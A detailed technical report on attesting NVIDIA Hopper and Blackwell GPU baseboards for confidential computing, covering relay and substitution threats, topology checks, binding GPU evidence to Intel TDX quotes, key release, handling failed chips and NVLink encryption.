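This fills one of the gaps in the PPCIe verifier's result for a remote relying party, because a single signed token covers both the VM and the GPUs. One request can include up to eight GPUs, the number on a full baseboard.

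But the batch doesn't cover the switches. Each entry in the request holds one GPU's report and certificates, Intel's software collects evidence only from GPUs, and the sample tokens contain only GPU claims. Eight GPUs and four switches would also exceed the batch limit. A Hopper customer in PPCIe mode still has to attest the four switches with NVIDIA's tools and run the topology check. Intel's sample tokens come from Blackwell GPUs, where leaving out the switches matters less because the GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic.

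Intel's sample policies, like NVIDIA's, require every GPU in the request to pass but don't check how many GPUs the request includes. Intel accepts requests with fewer than eight, so a customer should add a rule that checks the number.

The customer also has to check the token's contents. By default, Intel issues a token even if the VM or the GPUs don't satisfy the customer's policy, and the token lists which policies matched and which didn't. A key server that checked only for a valid Intel signature would release its key to a machine that had failed the customer's policy.

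Relying on two services also gives attestation more ways to fail. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a token, and the nonce may expire after a long delay, so Intel advises customers to build in retries. Intel can use a local copy of NVIDIA's verification software instead of calling NRAS, but that copy still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

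## How can a verifier tell that the devices belong to the same machine?

Twelve valid reports prove that eight GPUs and four switches are genuine, but not that they are all on the customer's board, because a chip's signature is the same wherever the chip is. The verifier also needs evidence of how the chips connect to one another and to the confidential VM. NVIDIA's topology check covers the connections between chips, while software inside the VM is mostly responsible for checking their connections to the VM.

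### Relay and substitution

In a relay attack, the verifier sends a challenge to what it takes to be the local chip. The attacker forwards the challenge to a genuine, healthy chip in another server and sends back that chip's signed answer. The attacker forges nothing, so every signature and certificate is valid.

The operator might substitute one device for another by installing a chip that the customer hasn't approved, or by replacing a chip after it has passed attestation.

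A malicious operator could load altered firmware onto one switch so that it copies the customer's traffic. That switch can't pass attestation, because its measurements no longer match NVIDIA's manifest, but the operator could leave it in the customer's machine and answer the verifier with a report from a healthy switch.

### What the nonces bind

A nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, but not from relaying a new one. The nonce isn't secret, and a chip will sign any nonce it receives, so an attacker can forward a fresh one to a distant chip. A strict time limit wouldn't help much, because a signal takes only about a microsecond to reach a server 100 metres away and return, while a GPU probably takes far longer to produce a report.

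The sample run from the previous section used one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. The program generated both nonces in a single run, so a customer who trusts the program knows that the GPU and switch reports belong to the same session. A remote relying party that receives only the two results sees two unrelated nonces, so it can't rule out that the reports were produced days apart.

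Version 2.x of the verifier can close this gap because it accepts a nonce from the user. An example command in NVIDIA's quick start guide loads one file of GPU reports and one file of switch reports, with a single nonce for both. The relying party can therefore choose a nonce, require it in all twelve reports, and know that every chip signed in response to the relying party's request. If the user doesn't supply a nonce, the verifier generates one, and a remote party again has to trust that the verifier used a fresh one.

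Intel's sample tokens also use one nonce for all the GPUs in a request, but a shared nonce doesn't show where the chips are.

### The identifiers in the results

The verifier needs each chip to identify its neighbours as evidence of its location. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims format has three fields for this. NVIDIA calls the identifiers "physical data interfaces", or PDIs.

| Claim | Where it appears | What it appears to contain |
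|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` | Each GPU's result | Identifiers of the switches that the GPU connects to |
| `x-nvidia-switch-pdi` | Each switch's result | The switch's own identifier |
| `x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis` | Each switch's result | Identifiers of the GPUs that the switch connects to |

The last column is an interpretation, because NVIDIA's descriptions are very short. The GPU field is described only as "Unique physical data interfaces from GPUs to NVSwitches". The word "unique" suggests the list omits duplicates. A Hopper GPU has 18 links to only four switches, so its list should have four entries, and each switch's list should have eight. The GPUs' lists and the switches' lists would then cover the same 32 GPU-switch pairs.

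A list without duplicates wouldn't show how many links join each pair, so if one of the five links between a GPU and a switch were dead, the lists would probably look the same. If someone had diverted that link to a foreign switch, a fifth identifier should appear.

NVIDIA's documentation doesn't explain how the topology check compares these fields, or confirm that it uses them. The verifier's architecture page gives the aim of ensuring that the devices "are securely connected in the expected configuration", but no rule for deciding whether they are. A customer who depends on the exact rule should read the verifier's code, which NVIDIA publishes in its nvTrust repository.

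The program presumably read the connections from the chips' reports or got them from the drivers, rather than from the claims. The sample run's commands are for version 1.x, which uses version 2.0 of the claims format by default. That format has none of the three fields, yet the topology check succeeded. If the identifiers are in the part of the report that the chip signs, nobody can change them on the way to the verifier, but identifiers from a driver are only as reliable as the driver.

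A remote relying party can repeat the check itself only if the tokens it receives include the identifiers. Version 2.0 tokens don't include them, and version 3.0 tokens may not, because NVIDIA marks all three fields as optional. Intel's sample version 3.0 tokens omit the GPU field, although they come from Blackwell GPUs, which don't use PPCIe.

### A board with two GPUs and two switches

The example below shows a check that these fields would allow. NVIDIA's own check may differ.

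Suppose a small board has GPUs A and B and switches S1 and S2, with each GPU connected to both switches. S2 has altered firmware, and the operator has relayed a report from S9, a healthy switch on another board with GPUs C and D.

| Report | Honest board | Board with a relayed report |
|---|---|---|
| GPU A | Connects to S1 and S2 | Connects to S1 and S2 |
| GPU B | Connects to S1 and S2 | Connects to S1 and S2 |
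| First switch | Is S1, connects to A and B | Is S1, connects to A and B |
| Second switch | Is S2, connects to A and B | Is S9, connects to C and D |

On the honest board, both GPUs list the same two switches, and both switches list the same two GPUs. The verifier has a report from each switch.

In the second case, all four reports are still valid. The signatures are correct, the nonces match, and S9 runs firmware that NVIDIA approved. But both GPUs list S2, and the verifier has no report from S2. Neither GPU lists S9. The two switches also list different GPUs, which can't happen on a board where every GPU connects to every switch. Any of these mismatches is enough to fail the board.

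Comparing the GPUs' lists with the switches' lists can expose an attack that the GPUs' lists alone would miss. Suppose the altered switch could identify itself to its neighbours as S9. GPUs A and B would then list S1 and S9, and the relayed report would seem to fit. The verifier would still catch the attack, because the real S9 lists C and D as its GPUs. To pass that test too, the attacker would have to surround the real S9 with devices that identify themselves as A and B. Whether a switch can give a false identifier depends on how the chips exchange identifiers over NVLink, which NVIDIA doesn't explain in its descriptions of the claims.

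A switch's result includes the switch's own PDI, but a GPU's result has no equivalent field. Its `ueid` field is a general device identifier, and NVIDIA doesn't say that this is the same number the switches record. A relying party that works only from the tokens might be unable to match an entry in a switch's list to the GPU whose report it holds. This probably matters little, because a GPU on another board would list that board's switches, and the verifier could still catch the mismatch from the GPU's list.

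Consistent lists also don't prove that the board is complete. If the operator physically removed GPU B, GPU A would list both switches and both switches would list only A. The lists would match, so the verifier still has to check the number of devices.

### When the whole board is somewhere else

The topology check can pass even when the reports come from a board that the customer's VM isn't using. If the operator relays all twelve reports from another healthy board, the GPU reports list the right switches, the switch reports list the right GPUs, and the counts are correct, because those twelve chips do form a board.

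To rule this out, the verifier has to connect the chips to the VM, and the VM can't rely on the host to report truthfully what it has been given. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system that uses Intel TDX and the H100 to prove facts about how someone trained or ran an AI model, assumes that the adversary controls the host. It trusts the H100 hardware but not, by default, the interface between the GPU and the VM, so the VM has to obtain an attestation token from the GPU to check that the GPU has the expected configuration. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI workloads across CPU and GPU TEEs, likewise has a relying party inside the VM challenge the GPU with a nonce.

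A challenge from inside the VM can still be relayed, so the report needs a link to the channel that carries the customer's data. When a Hopper GPU starts in confidential mode, the driver in the VM and a processor on the GPU negotiate a shared secret using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). According to Gu and colleagues, all the keys that protect data between the VM and the GPU derive from this secret. Only the GPU that took part in the negotiation can decrypt what the VM sends.

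Suppose the host presents the VM with a program that imitates a GPU. The driver negotiates encryption keys with this fake GPU. When the VM requests an attestation report, the fake forwards the nonce to a genuine H100 and returns the H100's report. The report passes verification, so the VM encrypts its data and sends it to the fake, which can decrypt it.

The defence is to make the GPU prove during key negotiation that it has the same identity as the chip that signs the report. SPDM allows a device to sign the negotiation with a certified key, which would expose the fake if the driver checks the signature and matches it to the report. Gu and colleagues found that one processor on the GPU negotiates the keys, and their evidence suggests that a different one produces the report. A customer therefore relies on both NVIDIA's closed firmware and the driver to link the key negotiation to the report.

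If that link holds, relaying becomes almost harmless. The host could still forward the VM's encrypted traffic to a genuine GPU in another building, but this would only lengthen the connection. For secrecy, the customer needs the chips that passed attestation to be the ones that receive the data, and being in the same box is a convenient sign of this.

The session keys also help protect against later substitution. If the host swapped a GPU while the customer was using the machine, the new GPU wouldn't have the keys and couldn't read the VM's traffic. The driver would have to negotiate a new session, and the customer should attest the new GPU before using it.

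The topology check can then extend the protection to the switches. The VM shares keys with each of the eight GPUs, the GPUs identify the four switches they connect to, and the verifier has a valid report from each switch. If all three steps are sound, the protection covers all twelve chips.

### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU evidence

A remote relying party, such as a key server, can't observe the VM's session with the GPUs. It receives a CPU-signed report on the VM (Intel calls this a quote) and separate reports signed by the GPUs. It needs evidence that these reports belong together, and in practice software inside the VM provides it.

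The relying party needs to check the CPU, the GPUs, and the link between them. If it checks only the GPUs, the VM might be an ordinary one whose memory the hypervisor can read, so results computed in the GPUs' protected memory would be exposed once they reached the VM. Gu and colleagues add that the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the VM can undermine the GPU's protection as well. If the relying party checks only the CPU, the VM may be sending its data to a fake GPU. If it checks both but not that they belong to the same machine, the operator can pair a valid CPU quote from one machine with valid GPU reports from another.

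Intel's combined token doesn't by itself show that the CPU and GPU evidence came from one machine, because Intel's client software collects the two separately. Intel's guide allows the GPU to be in a different server from the VM, as long as the GPU's driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A relying party that requires the CPU and GPU to be in the same machine needs further evidence.

One way to provide it is to put the GPU evidence inside the CPU's quote. A TDX quote has a field for data chosen by the software in the VM, and the CPU's signature covers this field. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for renting computers from strangers that works this way:

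1. A validator, a computer that checks the rented machines, sends the VM a fresh nonce.
2. Software in the VM runs NVIDIA's attestation tools and obtains a signed report on all the attached GPUs.
3. It combines this report with details about the machine and places them in the quote's user-data field.
4. The validator forwards the quote to a key service, which has Intel's and NVIDIA's parts verified. The VM's disk stays encrypted if attestation fails.

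The field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it must contain a hash of the GPU report, with the report itself sent alongside. Nobody can then swap in a different GPU report without invalidating the quote.

The quote proves only that software in this VM included the GPU's report, not that the GPU is attached to the VM. If the software works as intended and got the report from the GPU it shares keys with, the quote correctly links the two. But altered software could include a report relayed from anywhere, and the CPU would still sign the quote. The relying party therefore has to check the VM's measurements, which must cover the software that collects the GPU report and adds it to the quote. Many deployments probably get this step wrong, because a quote can be valid without covering that software.

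The same system ties each VM to one IP address and requires all later attestation requests to come from that address. This makes it harder for an operator to copy the encrypted disk to another machine or relay attestation from another network. It's a weak test of location, because an operator who controls the local network can send traffic from several machines through one address.

*C8s* (2026), a confidential version of the Kubernetes cluster manager, treats the CPU as the anchor for the whole machine. Each machine includes its GPU evidence in a combined report, and a central service verifies it alongside the CPU's measurements. The relying party therefore makes a single decision about each machine and can't forget to check half of it. But this makes the CPU a single point of failure. The TEE.fail research of October 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can extract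 a CPU's attestation keys. The attacker could then forge a CPU report, which would make any binding between CPU and GPU worthless.

### NVIDIA's account of the open problems

NVIDIA doesn't regard binding as solved. At the Confidential Computing Summit on June 23, 2026, two of its engineers spoke about how the company's attestation has developed since Hopper and what rack-scale systems will require. In their abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026) list "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks" among the challenges they have faced, and say the talk covers open problems the industry has to solve together.

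The abstract doesn't specify which products have the problem, so it doesn't show that Hopper's topology check fails. A Hopper baseboard is also an easier case than most, since NVIDIA made all twelve chips and one VM controls them. Verifying that the baseboard and the CPU belong to the same machine is harder because a different company makes the CPU. NVIDIA can't make an Intel or AMD processor attest to which GPU is in a slot, and Intel and AMD can't change what an NVIDIA GPU signs.

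Nertney and Gilson also mention inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. Both problems affect binding. Intel's samples use one nonce for every GPU, while NVIDIA's Hopper sample uses separate nonces for GPUs and switches, so a relying party can't apply one rule about nonces to both. The fields that identify neighbouring chips are optional, so a policy that requires them will reject some legitimate machines. Kostal and colleagues' draft format lets a verifier report the binding as "unknown", and the relying party must then decide whether to release its key to chips that are all genuine but may not be in the same machine.

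## What happens when one GPU or switch on an eight-GPU baseboard fails to verify?

If one GPU or switch fails to verify, the whole board fails. NVIDIA doesn't support running PPCIe on only the GPUs that passed, so a customer can't drop a failed GPU and continue with the other seven. But the verifier only produces a result, and anyone with full control of the confidential VM can still use the GPUs. The customer therefore needs something outside the machine to act on the failure, usually a server that holds the decryption key.

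### Seven GPUs pass and one fails

Suppose GPU 3 has a firmware measurement that doesn't match NVIDIA's manifest, and the other eleven chips are healthy. The count comes to eight GPUs and four switches, and the pre-checks pass because every chip is in the right mode. The verifier then collects reports from all eight GPUs.

Version 2.6.3 of NVIDIA's local verification software checks each GPU in 30 numbered steps and compares measurements in the last one. GPU 3 therefore passes its certificate, nonce and signature checks before the mismatch appears. The claims show that GPU 3 is the one that failed, and the result for the group is false.

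In NVIDIA's sequence for the 2.x verifier, as in version 1.x, the program collects the switches' reports only if the GPUs pass, and it runs the topology check only if the switches pass too. After GPU 3 fails, it does neither, so the customer learns almost nothing about the switches. An operator could replace GPU 3, run the verifier again and discover that a switch is bad as well.

NVIDIA's sequence doesn't make the ready state conditional on successful verification. The program works out the overall result, sets the ready state and displays the outcome, but NVIDIA doesn't specify what it does with the ready state after a failure. The program probably leaves it off, which would be the sensible design, but a customer shouldn't depend on this without testing it.

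Version 2.x makes the test easy because it accepts a policy file. The customer can write a policy whose `nv_match` rule is always false, run the verifier on a healthy board that isn't yet ready, and then check the state with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q`. If the command shows "Ready", the verifier has set the GPUs to ready despite the failure.

The ready state also can't exclude GPU 3 while the other seven accept work, because it applies to every GPU in the VM. According to NVIDIA's *4.17. Device Commands*, part of the reference for its GPU management library, the function that sets the state takes only one argument, whether the GPUs accept new work, so a caller can't use it to choose individual GPUs.

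### All the GPUs pass and a switch fails

If the GPUs are healthy and one switch has the wrong firmware, the verifier gets further before it stops. The table compares this case with the failure of GPU 3, and with a board where every chip is genuine but the connections are wrong. The last two rows apply when the customer uses NRAS.

| Stage | One GPU fails | One switch fails | Only the connections are wrong |
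|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-checks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPU attestation | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Switch attestation | Doesn't run | Fails | Passes |
| Topology check | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Fails |
| NRAS result for the GPUs | False | True | True |
| NRAS result for the switches | None | False | True |

The failed switch is more dangerous than the failed GPU for a careless relying party, because NRAS has issued a valid, signed token showing that all eight GPUs passed. A key server that requires only this token would release its key to a board where a switch might be copying the customer's data.

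A topology failure is even easier to miss, because both signed results are true and only the program in the VM detects the problem. The relying party can repeat the check if it receives the chips' reports as well as the tokens. NVIDIA's code reads the neighbouring switches' identifiers from the message that contains the GPU's measurements, so the identifiers come from the GPU's report rather than the driver's records.

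### Fault or tampering?

A failed check rarely proves an attack, and most of the possible findings have a dull explanation.

| Finding | Most likely cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement doesn't match the manifest | Developer mode, a wrong setting or an unsupported version | Altered firmware or driver |
| A chip is in the wrong mode | The administrator missed it during setup | The operator left it unprotected on purpose |
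| NVIDIA has revoked a certificate | NVIDIA has withdrawn the device or software version | Someone exploiting a flaw that led to the withdrawal |
| A certificate is on hold | A pre-release driver | Unlikely |
| No manifest exists for the version | NVIDIA doesn't support that version for confidential computing | Unlikely |
| A verification service doesn't answer | A network or service fault | The operator is blocking it |
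| The connections don't match | Dead links or a faulty chip | A relayed report or substituted chip |
| A device is missing | A firmware or driver fault | The operator withheld it |

Wrong measurements and wrong connections are the most suspicious failures. Old but official firmware doesn't normally cause a measurement mismatch, because the verifier checks the measurements against the manifest for whichever version the chip reports. A mismatch means the chip differs from that version.

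NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of failure. A separate guide of the same name, for the Python software, adds developer mode and unsupported versions. A wrong setting is probably more common than altered firmware, since the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But the verifier can't tell the two apart, so the customer should assume the firmware was altered until the chip passes.

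A wrong mode is harder to interpret because the operator chooses the mode. NVIDIA's code gets the PPCIe setting from the driver. Until version 2.6.3, the code treated any nonzero value as PPCIe, but it now requires the specific value for PPCIe. Newer attestation reports also include a field for the mode, but comments in the code suggest that this report format arrived with Blackwell, so a Hopper report may not have the field.

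If a GPU's certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the customer stop using the GPU and get a replacement. If the revoked certificate belongs to a manifest, the hardware may be fine, and moving to a driver or firmware version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked should solve the problem.

A certificate on hold fails unless the customer uses the 1.x verifier's `--allow-hold-cert` option, which is reasonable only on a test machine with a pre-release driver. The 2.x verifier's list of options doesn't include it.

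NRAS returns one error code when a manifest doesn't exist, which calls for a supported version, and another when it couldn't download the manifest, which calls for a retry. In both cases the claim is empty and gives no evidence about whether the GPU is good or bad. A relying party should treat this as a failure. In NVIDIA's local software, failing to fetch a manifest raises an error that appears, from the structure of the code, to end the whole run. One missing manifest could therefore leave healthy GPUs without a result.

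### When a device disappears

A chip that isn't on the PCIe bus can't send a report. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 1.6.0 of the firmware for Hopper baseboards increased the risk that a GPU or switch would drop off the bus during a power cycle. Rebooting the system brings the device back. NVIDIA fixed the fault in version 1.7.0 and recommends 1.8.0 or newer.

Software faults can look similar. In January 2026, a user on NVIDIA's forum described passing eight H20s, which are also Hopper GPUs, and four switches to a VM on AMD SEV-SNP (*Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA PPCIe*). The user confirmed that all eight GPUs were in PPCIe mode, but the driver could start only four. All eight started with SEV-SNP and PPCIe off, so the chips themselves were probably fine. In another thread, *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, none of the four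 switches would start. The hardware was probably fine there too, because the user had tried servers from several vendors, and a setup mistake is much more likely than tampering with all of them.

NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* for the PPCIe verifier covers other ordinary faults, such as a switch driver that doesn't match the GPU driver. It recommends reinstalling the GPU driver and Fabric Manager if the management library doesn't respond.

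A hostile operator can also produce the same symptom by withholding a device. If GPU 3 would fail attestation, for example, the operator could remove it from the VM and hope that the customer doesn't count the reports. The GPU might still have working NVLink connections to the switches, and the operator would now control it. A customer should therefore treat a missing device as a failure even when a firmware bug is the likely cause.

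### Who enforces the result?

The ready state is weak enforcement because anyone with root access inside the VM can set it by running `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`, without attesting the GPUs first. With NVIDIA's newer C++ software, the user or the software managing the machine must set the state in a separate step after attestation. The PPCIe verifier sets it automatically, which is why NVIDIA tells customers to run the verifier as root.

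Cloud companies' instructions show how easily the ready state can be set without attestation. Google Cloud tells users to run the command after each reboot. In Alibaba Cloud's setup guide, a start-up service runs the command automatically as soon as NVIDIA's background driver service starts. The start-up service performs no attestation. The customer may still attest the machine separately, but the ready state on such a machine shows only that the start-up service has run.

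Developer mode, which lets programmers use debugging tools on the GPU, is another exception because it turns on the ready state by default. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, but the driver still accepts work from a customer who doesn't check. The status was also "Ready" in the forum case where four of the eight GPUs worked.

So the ready state mainly keeps a customer who controls the VM from accidentally using the GPUs before attesting them. It doesn't protect one party from another. Suppose an AI developer lets a hospital run its model in a VM that the hospital administers. If GPU 3 fails verification, the hospital's administrator can still set the ready state with one command, and the developer might never find out.

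The developer has better protection if the model's files are encrypted and the key is on a server that the hospital and the cloud company don't control. The exchange could work like this:

1. The VM asks the server for the key, and the server replies with a fresh nonce.
2. The VM returns the CPU's report on itself, along with reports from the eight GPUs and four switches.
3. The server has all the reports verified, counts the devices and compares their connections.
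4. If everything passes, the server encrypts the key so that only this VM can read it. If GPU 3 fails, the server refuses.

After a refusal, the administrator can still set the ready state, and all eight GPUs will accept work, but the model's files remain encrypted. Giving the 2.x verifier old report files and their old nonce might produce a pass inside the VM, but the server would still reject the old reports because they don't contain its new nonce.

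NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a sample configuration that uses key release on a server with RTX Pro 6000 GPUs and one GPU per VM. The model provider has to register a hash of the VM's disk image before the server releases a production key. The VM has no root shell and doesn't accept SSH logins. These restrictions matter because the VM holds the key after it passes verification, and an administrator with a root shell could copy it.

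The template has a field for "positive/negative tests", but the sample entry contains only successes: the VM boots, attestation succeeds, the server releases a test key and the model answers requests. A server that releases its key to everyone would pass all of these tests, so a customer should also confirm that the server withholds the key when a GPU fails to verify, when a switch fails to verify and when a device is missing.

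Withholding the key protects only the data encrypted with it. Patient records might reach the VM over an ordinary network connection, so the hospital's own systems also need to check the attestation result before they send anything.

### Can the customer use the other seven GPUs?

NVIDIA supports PPCIe mode only with the whole board in one VM, so it does not support excluding the failed GPU or switch and continuing in that mode with the rest. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its Confidential Containers architecture, also rules out configuring only some of a server's GPUs for confidential computing.

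The restriction exists for security, because GPU 3 stays linked to all four switches even if software ignores it, and the other GPUs send plain text through those switches. Fabric Manager might be able to configure the switches so that GPU 3 can't reach its neighbours, but the customer would then need evidence that this isolation works, and NVIDIA's verifier doesn't provide any. A bad switch is worse, because every GPU's traffic passes through it.

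The supported fallback is the ordinary confidential mode, in which each GPU goes to a separate VM and the switches stay outside the trust boundary. To use it, the operator has to shut down the VM and change the whole board's mode. According to Lenovo's setup instructions, the new setting survives a reboot. The customer can then attest seven GPUs separately and leave GPU 3 unused. If the bad chip was a switch, all eight GPUs are still usable.

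This keeps some workloads running, but not the ones people usually buy a baseboard for. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80. The model would run across several GPUs in PPCIe mode, but it doesn't fit on one. Seven copies of a smaller model would work well.

The fallback may also be unavailable to customers of NVIDIA's container platform. *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to assign all of a host's GPUs to one VM, even for single-GPU use. But the introduction to PPCIe allows a separate VM for each GPU, so a customer should ask the operator which rule applies before relying on the fallback.

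### Getting the board back into service

For a measurement mismatch, NVIDIA's advice is to reset the device, reload the driver and attest again. If the mismatch remains, the customer should stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. For the whole board, a reasonable order is:

1. Keep the key withheld and save the verifier's two log files, `verifier.log` and `attestation_sdk.log`.
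2. Check that all twelve devices are present. If one is missing, have the operator reboot the whole server, since restarting only the VM may not bring the device back.
3. If the error came from a network service, try again with a new nonce.
4. Otherwise, have the operator confirm the mode of every device, then reset the failed device and restart the VM.
5. Compare the driver and firmware with the combinations in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, and update them if necessary.
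6. If the device still fails, replace it or move to another server.
7. Attest all twelve devices again before releasing the key.

The last step has to cover the whole board because the failed run may never have reached the switches and a repair can change the connections. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, so a customer whose policy accepts only an older version should change the policy before the operator updates the board.

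Most of these steps depend on the operator, who is also the adversary in the threat model. That is acceptable as long as the customer doesn't take the operator's word for the outcome. If the operator replaces GPU 3, the new chip will pass verification, but if the operator only claims to have replaced it, the old chip should fail again. The customer should also send the logs to NVIDIA, since the machine's owner might be responsible for the failure.

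The main drawback is downtime, since a fault in any of the twelve chips stops all eight GPUs. An operator who offers PPCIe therefore needs a spare server more than an operator who rents out GPUs individually.

### When a chip changes after it has passed

An attestation result describes the board at the time of the check. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation in its release notes but doesn't specify how often.

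Replacing a GPU's firmware normally requires a reset, which also destroys the keys the GPU shares with the VM. The customer's software is therefore likely to detect the reset, even between checks.

Switches need more care because the keys that protect data on its way to the GPUs don't depend on them. If an operator managed to restart a switch with altered firmware, the GPUs' sessions with the VM could survive. NVLink traffic would stop, and the customer's job would probably crash. The Fabric Manager log in the forum thread about the failed switches shows a setting that aborts GPU jobs when Fabric Manager exits. To the customer, the crash would look like an ordinary hardware fault. The risk is that a recovery script then restarts Fabric Manager and the job without attesting the switches again.

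Repeated attestation limits how long such a change can go unnoticed. With a check every hour, a permanent change made at a random moment would go undetected for half an hour on average and an hour at most. More frequent checks would shorten that time, but an attacker who restores the original firmware before the next check may escape detection. Repeated checks are also unlikely to catch someone who exploits a bug in approved firmware while it is running, because the measurements from start-up would still match.

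Repeated attestation may be most useful for catching changes that NVIDIA makes. If NVIDIA revokes a driver's manifest because of a newly discovered flaw, a machine running that driver will fail its next check even if it passed the day before and nothing in it has changed. A customer who attests only at start-up might run the flawed driver for months.

A failed repeat check can't undo the release of a key. The model is already in the GPUs' memory, and a bad switch may have copied some of the data. Turning the ready state off may not stop jobs that are already running, since NVIDIA says only that it controls whether the GPUs accept new work. The hospital can limit the damage by having its systems stop sending records as soon as a check fails or is overdue. The VM's software should then erase its copy of the key and shut down, so that it has to pass attestation again before it can load the model.

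## What changes on eight-GPU Blackwell baseboards?

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink, so the switches carry only ciphertext, whereas on Hopper they carry plaintext. The operator can therefore keep running the switches, and several customers can share one board. But customers get no signed evidence about the switches or the software that configures them, and how much that matters depends on the encryption.

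### What the encryption covers

When GPU 0 sends a tensor to GPU 5 on a Blackwell board, dedicated hardware in GPU 0 encrypts it, a switch forwards the ciphertext, and GPU 5 decrypts it. Altered switch firmware could copy only ciphertext, and so could someone who tapped the wiring between the chips, an attack that PPCIe does not protect against. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* therefore places the switches outside the trusted computing base (the trust boundary).

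On Blackwell boards, the operator puts every GPU into the ordinary confidential mode rather than PPCIe mode, whether a customer gets one GPU or eight. The *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) tells operators to set a mode on the switches only for Hopper.

Data still travels between the CPU and the GPUs through bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster alternative for Blackwell called TDISP, a standard for securely assigning a PCIe device to a confidential VM. With TDISP, hardware encrypts the PCIe link and the GPU doesn't need bounce buffers, but the CPU, firmware and driver must all support it.

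NVIDIA has explained NVLink encryption in much less detail than PCIe encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur spend several pages on PCIe and mention NVLink encryption in one sentence. They don't explain how the GPUs agree on NVLink keys, or whether NVLink messages carry tags against tampering, as PCIe messages do. They write that the GPU uses AES-GCM, which provides such tags, on all paths in and out, but this can't be literally true of every mode because PPCIe leaves NVLink unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe NVLink traffic as protected against tampering, but they measured only performance and took the security as given.

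### What a hostile switch can still do

A switch can still deny service by dropping or delaying traffic. It can also alter the ciphertext. The receiving GPU will reject altered messages if they carry authentication tags. Otherwise, it will decrypt them into wrong numbers, and the attacker could corrupt a model's answers without being able to read them.

A switch with altered routing tables could send a message to the wrong GPU, but a GPU without the key would receive only ciphertext.

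Encryption also doesn't hide traffic patterns. A switch needs each message's destination to route it, and it can record the message's size and time. An operator might use these records to estimate the length of a prompt or reply. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model. If those parts are on different GPUs, the destinations depend on the text and could reveal more about it. The host can already observe the size and timing of transfers through the bounce buffers, so the switches add detail to an existing leak.

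### When did multi-GPU support ship?

NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 conflict on how many Blackwell GPUs one confidential VM can use. Nertney and Mandakolathur list a current mode in which one VM gets up to eight, but NVIDIA allows only one B200 per VM in its release notes. The release notes are the better guide to what customers could run.

In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA promised support in an upcoming release. A later reply confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems work with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

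Nertney added Blackwell to the deployment guide on January 7, 2026, and the April edition lists the B200 in single- and multi-GPU configurations. The only change noted for April is to nomenclature, so the multi-GPU entry was probably there in January. That would put the release between August 2025 and early January 2026. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, the cloud company Corvex completed a production deployment on March 3, 2026. The April guide doesn't list the B300, but NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* includes the B200 and B300 among the boards that support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

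### Does attestation include the switches?

The attestation evidence on Blackwell appears not to cover the switches. In its Blackwell blog post, NVIDIA describes the evidence as the GPU's report combined with measurements of the confidential VM, and does not mention switches.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Hang Yin and Kevin Wang, May 2026) reports a similar result on a real machine, an eight-GPU B300 server. Its list of what a customer can verify contains the evidence from Intel TDX, the GPUs' reports, their confidential mode and ready state, and the health and layout of the NVLink connections as they appear inside the VM, but no switch reports.

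The customer's VM may not be able to request one. The host manages the B300 board's two switches through network cards, and when Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs at once, neither VM could see those cards.

A customer with a full Blackwell board collects eight reports, one from each GPU, whereas a Hopper customer collects twelve. The Blackwell customer can't compare the GPUs' lists of switches with the switches' lists of GPUs, as a Hopper customer can, because the switches' lists are missing. The customer still needs to count the GPU reports.

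### Sharing one board

Fabric Manager can divide a Blackwell board into fabric partitions, which are groups of GPUs that the switches let communicate only with each other. Ubicloud, a cloud company that rents out B200s this way, writes that GPUs in a partition keep their full NVLink bandwidth and can't exchange traffic with GPUs in other partitions.

On the B300, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with a single GPU. A customer who needs three GPUs has to take four, whereas PPCIe would require all eight. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds per customer.

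They then started confidential VMs on partitions of different sizes:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One VM with two GPUs | Both GPUs ran work and could access each other's memory, copying data at 510 GB/s |
| Two VMs at once, two GPUs each | Each VM saw only its own GPUs, with confidential mode on and healthy connections |
| One VM with four GPUs | Connections were healthy, but a software problem kept them from testing a workload |
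| Two VMs at once, four GPUs each | Both VMs started and their GPUs passed attestation, but a software problem blocked workloads |
| Eight GPUs | They checked the layout only, because a bug in Fabric Manager blocked the workload |

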